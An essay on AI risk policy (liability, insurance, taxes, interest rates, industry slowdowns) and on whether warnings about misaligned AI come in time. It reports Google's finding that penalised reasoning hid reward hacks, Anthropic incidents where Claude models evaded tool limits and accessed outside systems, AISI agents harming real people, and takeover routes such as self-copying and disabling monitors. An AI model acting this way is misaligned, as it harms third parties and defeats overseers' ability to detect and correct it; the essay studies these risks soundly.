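Courts can make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes. If careless testing leads to a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage, a firm worth $1 trillion can pay for all of it, so it has a reason to test carefully. Liability works less well when victims can't prove what caused their loss. It fails for a $1,000 trillion catastrophe, because the firm could pay only a thousandth of the cost, and there might be no courts left to order it to pay.

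Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. But he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to extend liability to disasters that no court could compensate. When a developer's system causes a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. For example, if that conduct had a 0.01% chance of causing $1,000 trillion of harm, the extra damages might be $100 billion. This would make developers pay while they still can, but the court would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute. The proposal also requires a smaller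 accident to happen first.

Insurance could put a price on risk in advance, because insurers would charge careless developers more. But insurers need a record of past losses to set premiums. Leigh contrasts AI with house fires, whose yearly chance insurers can measure at about 1 in 300. He also points out that people not yet born cannot buy insurance or sue. No insurer could pay out after a $1,000 trillion loss, so cover against it would be worthless.

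Insurers have started to avoid even much smaller AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Such exclusions remove the price signal of a premium, but they also leave more of the loss with the business that uses the AI. That gives the business a reason to choose a reliable model, at least for losses it could survive.

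A Pigouvian tax would charge developers for the expected harm of what they build. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies leave out of their decisions, but warn that estimates of it are inherently speculative. In the earlier example, the right tax is $100 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, $1 trillion if it is 0.1%, and $10 trillion if it is 1%. Congress could tax each CFC in proportion to the damage it did because chemists had measured that damage, but nobody can yet measure the expected harm of an AI model.

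Governments could tax something easier to measure, such as the specialised chips that developers use to train models. Jones suggests using the revenue from a chip tax to pay for safety research. The tax would make all large AI projects more expensive, but careful and careless developers with the same number of chips would pay the same amount. Some companies might also move their computing abroad.

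Tax proposals in the United States have mostly had aims other than safety. Faivre and Cen describe plans from two senators. Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund, and Mark Kelly proposes a fund to support workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. These measures could share out AI's gains or reduce its local harms, but they would give developers little reason to choose a safer model.

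### Interest rates as a market forecast

Financial markets might still provide a warning, even if they do not charge developers for the risk. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save today. If everyone tries to save less and borrow more, lenders can charge higher rates.

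In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the expected growth in their consumption, and the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If investors expected 10% growth, it would be about 11%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be about 8%.

Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Later evidence has not shown the rise in rates they were looking for. A study of American bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for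 weeks. In the study's model, this means investors expected less growth, thought an extreme outcome less likely, or both. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Low interest rates are better evidence about expected growth than about extinction. An investor who correctly predicts a boom can enjoy the profits, but one who correctly predicts extinction profits only if other investors become frightened and push rates up while there is still time to spend the money. The few people who expect a disaster therefore have little reason to bet large sums on it. They could borrow to enjoy themselves now, but they would still owe the money if they were wrong. Fear can even lower rates if it makes people save more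 in case they survive a difficult period.

Even if markets priced the risk of extinction correctly, the resulting rise in interest rates would affect all borrowers, including those who did not cause the risk. Data centres would cost more to finance, but so would houses, hospitals and long-term safety research. A developer that caused the risk would pay no more for a loan than an equally creditworthy developer that had reduced it.

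### What companies and governments can do together

There are few enough leading developers for them to negotiate, which makes AI more like the production of CFCs than like fishing. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously.

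Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. The companies would have to agree on limits and check each other's compliance, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot restrain itself because its moral concerns conflict with its self-interest. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

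Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by asking for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to independent testing, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A waiting period that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting alone. In November these proposals were still an early outline for a law.

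A national government has a much stronger incentive than a company to prevent a catastrophe. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the harm in the earlier example fell on countries in proportion to their output, the country's expected loss would be $250 billion, compared with $1 billion for the firm. The $20 billion safety programme would reduce the country's expected loss by $125 billion, so the government should pay for it even if no other country contributed. As with CFCs, acting alone could be worthwhile for a large enough country, provided that foreign developers did not then build the same dangerous system.

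The American government has moved slightly in this direction. Goertzel reports that the White House pushed back against the September essay, but by the end of November Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended evaluators inside AI companies, and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These measures help companies and governments learn about problems, but don't require any developer to slow down.

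Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much AI development needs to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He opposes stopping development because he believes AI can be built safely, brings great benefits, and must not reach authoritarian states first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. American law might achieve much of what is needed if Amodei is right about the time required, but if Lifland is right, it would not allow enough time unless China slowed down too.

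## Misaligned AI: would warnings come in time, and could the damage be undone

Slowing AI down helps only if people learn in time that a system is dangerous and can still repair the harm. Copper buyers learn of a shortage when the price rises, and the ore is still there when a new mine opens. When an AI model becomes less trustworthy, no price goes up, so developers have to judge it by tests, what it writes, and accidents.

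### How a safety measure can mislead

Many leading AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests but fails on everything else.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized such shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone counting them would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's further finding that features associated with hacking became 26% more common in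 the model's answers.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks in a batch at the start and 126 at the end, an increase of 26%. The number of hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect a change in the model's vocabulary rather than its behaviour.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is fair evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But the penalised run was small and Google did not use it for any product, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

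The result resembles hyperstability in northern cod, where catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. One difference is that training changes a model so that it scores better on whatever the developer rewards, while fish do not respond to being measured. If the developer penalises visible signs of hacking, the model can improve its score by hacking less or by leaving fewer signs.

Scientists can repeat a research survey of cod without making it less useful, but an independent test of an AI model can lose its value if developers train on the results or keep discarding versions that fail until one passes. Suppose 90 of every 100 versions have a hidden fault, and a test catches 90% of the faulty ones. Nine faulty versions pass along with the ten sound ones, so a version that passes still has almost an even chance of being faulty. If only ten in 100 have the fault, one faulty version passes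 along with 90 sound ones, and the chance falls to about 1%. How reassuring a pass is therefore depends on how common hidden faults are, and researchers disagree about that.

Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised keeps it more useful as a warning, but developers then have to discourage the hacking itself in other ways.

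A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Google considered this possibility, along with deliberate underperformance, when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon for chemical and biological dangers (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). More generally, the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models (the most advanced of their time) are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

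A model can leave its shortcuts unmentioned without wanting to deceive anyone. In Google's run, training may have favoured answers with fewer telltale words. The argument that a catastrophic danger could stay hidden also assumes that a model could acquire a harmful long-term aim and conceal it as effectively as this one left out its shortcuts. A shortcut on a single task is much easier to hide than a plan that takes months and leaves traces on other people's computers.

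### Incidents that developers noticed

Developers also learn from visible failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

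Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In these cases, people found the faults while the damage was small and then changed their practices.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four more serious incidents that Anthropic had already dealt with. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

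Anthropic's first search missed one of these incidents. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the scan had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

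About seven months passed between the fourth incident and its discovery. The wider search is reassuring because it covered so much, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. A weakness that leads a model to break into a system could also lead it to overlook break-ins by other copies, though not necessarily. Having people check a random sample of the transcripts that neither scan flagged would help show how much the search missed.

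Anthropic has since added a classifier, an automated detector for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also checked recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. It found configuration errors that models had exploited, but no case of a model compromising an outside system.

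In August the UK's AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

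These responses took weeks or months, whereas Canada took more than three years to close the cod fishery after its scientists called for a drastic cut. But the AI developers and testers had a much easier decision. Better monitoring costs far less than withdrawing a profitable model or halting research for a year, and nobody lost a livelihood. The incidents are good evidence that AI organisations will fix the problems they find when those are cheap to fix, but weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a warning that threatened its business.

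Relying on incidents as warnings assumes that dangerous faults show up first in weaker systems, while the damage is still small. That seems likely for clumsy faults, such as a tendency to ignore restrictions. It is less certain for a system that can recognise when misbehaviour would fail, because it might cause no incidents until it had a good chance of success. People could therefore see a series of small, corrected failures whether or not a larger one was coming.

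It would also be a mistake to treat every quiet period as concealment and every incident as proof of danger, because then nothing could ever reassure anyone. Incidents are more informative when researchers say in advance what they expect to see. For example, if models sometimes hide serious misbehaviour, they should also sometimes fail to hide it, and a careful search through hundreds of millions of transcripts should find a few of those failures.

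### The argument from gradual diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will usually be time to learn from mistakes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a new method, companies turn it into products, and people then have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because they had to redesign their factories to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

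That survey is old, and far more people use AI now. The argument depends less on the exact figure than on the claim that people adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads without killing anyone.

Slow adoption gives people a chance to discover misleading measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made. Hospitals found the fault by using the tool, and patients may have suffered in the meantime, but people noticed the error before it could spread through the whole economy.

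They also think people have many ways to control AI besides giving it the right aims. Engineers can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. They argue that companies will want these protections because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This argument is more convincing for faults that customers notice than for rare catastrophes, as the discussion of developers' incentives showed.

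Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. Companies may neglect safety when they can pass the cost to others, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulation in that case. A company could also grow so large that its failure would bring down much of civilisation. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their core claim that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. For example, improving its own design would not give a system a bank's passwords or permission to run a power station.

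In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged part of this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They clarified that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because a criminal can use a new AI tool without first reorganising a company.

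Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience to deal with that danger, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, paid outsiders to report flaws and released fixes faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that the American government has done little to prepare.

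Narayanan and Kapoor's point about criminals also applies to misaligned agents. An agent that breaks into a computer system does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. In the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute, agents affected outsiders during tests, which slow adoption by customers could not have prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a form of deployment, and that the remedy was the kind of outside limit they recommend. That is a good reply, but it means that some of the danger is inside AI companies, which adopt their own models faster than anyone else.

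The gradual-diffusion argument therefore assumes that AI systems gain power mainly when people choose to give it to them, and that people can withhold it while they learn. The argument is strongest for a system that runs a hospital or drives a lorry, and weakest for one that can copy itself, earn money or find software flaws without permission.

### The dispute over sudden progress

The gradual spread of AI gives people less time to learn if the technology changes completely before they can apply what they have learned. Some researchers expect this to happen once AI systems can do most of the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). That would be a threshold like those in lakes and fish stocks.

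AI already does much of the work of developing new AI. *TIME* reported that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic uses in developing future models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, has already begun.

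Google assessed its own research in October 2026 and found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and the whole process had not become significantly faster.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 30 days of a 100-day research project go to work that AI can do eight times as fast. With AI, the project takes about 74 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other 70 days would remain. A company can therefore write far more code without making discoveries much faster, especially if researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

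The same arithmetic is a reason not to be too reassured by Google's finding. If AI could do 60 of the project's 100 days of work eight times as fast, the whole project would go about twice as fast. At 90 days it would go nearly five times as fast, and at 100 days, eight times. Most of the speedup comes from the last tasks, so research could stay close to its old pace until shortly before it sped up dramatically. But those tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case the speedup could be a long way off.

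Faster research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because each advance may be harder than the one before. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each generation takes, depending on how much more work it requires than the one before.

| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
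|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 |

Progress accelerates only if research speed grows by more than the work required for each new generation. Even then, progress may not jump suddenly. If each generation required 1.4 times as much work as the one before, and research was about 1.5 times as fast, it would take only about 7% less time.

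The table also shows how acceleration could make a warning less useful. Suppose people discover a serious fault when the first generation appears, and a government needs 18 months to pass a law. In the middle row, companies will have built one newer generation by then. In the top row they will have built three, and the law may cover a fault that no longer matters but not a worse one that has appeared since.

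Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two, automated researchers would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. It adds that most of the public and most policymakers might not notice the early stages of a dramatic acceleration.

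According to Transformer, many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to automate their jobs soon, and some thought it plausible by the end of 2026. Humans were still involved in Google's research in October, so that date now looks too early for at least one leading company. In November, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) said in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI systems capable of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down.

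Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single turning point. Neither they nor Mowshowitz gave probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that society adopts new AI slowly does not depend on Google's finding, and would hold even if research sped up.

The employees who forecast rapid change know the most about what AI can do inside their companies, but they also have reasons to believe their work is important. Google's assessment also comes from inside a company, and a developer that wants to release a model benefits from finding that nothing dramatic has happened. Independent researchers could help settle the matter by measuring how long whole research projects take, because the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed.

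A warning would come too late only if research accelerated and the resulting systems could do great harm before people had adopted them widely. Evidence that AI has sped up parts of research supports the first assumption but has little bearing on the second.

### From a faulty product to a takeover

People could undo some kinds of AI damage within hours, but other kinds may be permanent. The easiest case is a faulty model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off and restore an older version. Even then, some harm may remain, since nobody can make stolen data secret again. Withdrawing the model also becomes more disruptive as more hospitals, banks and programmers come to depend on it. This kind of repair works only if the developer finds the fault, controls every copy and is willing to lose the revenue.

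A company loses control over copies of a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People can download and share the weights and remove the model's safeguards. If someone later finds a dangerous fault or ability, the company can publish a safer model, but it can't recall the old one. Theft of the weights has the same result. A developer that keeps the weights private can still release them later, so waiting has option value.

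Releasing a model irreversibly does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whichever model a customer has used, and a hospital can repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it. The danger of a release therefore depends on what the model can do and how quickly defenders can prepare, and a weak model may do no damage at all.

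Kapoor and Narayanan argue that withholding model weights would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly, because downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They think a longer delay would require governments to license models and restrict what researchers publish. They fear this expansion of state power would become permanent, so trying to avoid one irreversible loss might cause another.

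That fear has some basis, but governments sometimes give up such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan's own example is encryption software, which the American government tried to restrict until court rulings and executive decisions reversed the policy. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair the flaws that a new model has found, though the case for waiting is much weaker if nobody uses the time.

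A third kind of damage would happen without a dramatic failure. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments because those institutions no longer needed them. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power even where their formal rights are weak.

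A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and the government taxes a few AI companies instead, it loses much of that reason. Citizens may still vote, but AI systems might write the news they read and advise the officials they elect. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another, because a group that has lost economic power finds it harder to defend its political power.

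The combined effect of many AI systems could leave most people powerless even if no individual system is misaligned and each does what its owner asks. Some people would choose this outcome. Parekh describes "handoverism", the view that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI gently and voluntarily, and says that more of the people building AI hold this view than most of us realise.

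Such a change could be very hard to reverse, even if most people came to regret it. They might no longer have the skills to run essential services, or any way to force a government to listen. This is a form of hysteresis, because removing some of the AI systems would not by itself restore the old balance of power. But the change need not be permanent. People without economic power have won political rights before, and a country that kept human control of its courts, army and elections would have a better chance of recovering.

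The argument assumes that AI can replace nearly all valuable human work, and that companies and countries that keep people in charge lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first assumption. They expect people to move into instructing and supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to overseeing machines. If they are right, institutions will still need people. But supervising AI gives people much less influence if they merely approve whatever it recommends, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor also point out.

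A takeover, in which one or more misaligned AI systems seize control against people's wishes, could be harder to reverse than any of the environmental cases except extinction, because the systems that caused the damage would work against its repair. The chlorine in the stratosphere could not interfere with government bans on CFCs, but a capable AI system with aims of its own might copy itself to other computers, disable monitoring or threaten the people trying to shut it down, since a shutdown would prevent it from achieving those aims.

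This argument makes the strongest assumptions of the four. The system must have harmful aims that last beyond a single task, enough ability to defeat the people and other AI systems that oppose it, and access to the money, computers or machines it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the last condition and would prevent a takeover by limiting how much power any AI system can acquire. People who fear superintelligence doubt that such limits would hold, so they put more effort into giving AI the right aims.

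How well limits would hold depends partly on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and people have a 50% chance of catching the system at each step in time to stop it. If those chances are independent, the system gets through unnoticed only about 3% of the time. But if all five checks rely on one monitor with a blind spot, a system that gets past the first check may get past the rest, leaving its chance of success near 50%. Several different safeguards, run by different people, offer much more protection than one safeguard repeated five times.
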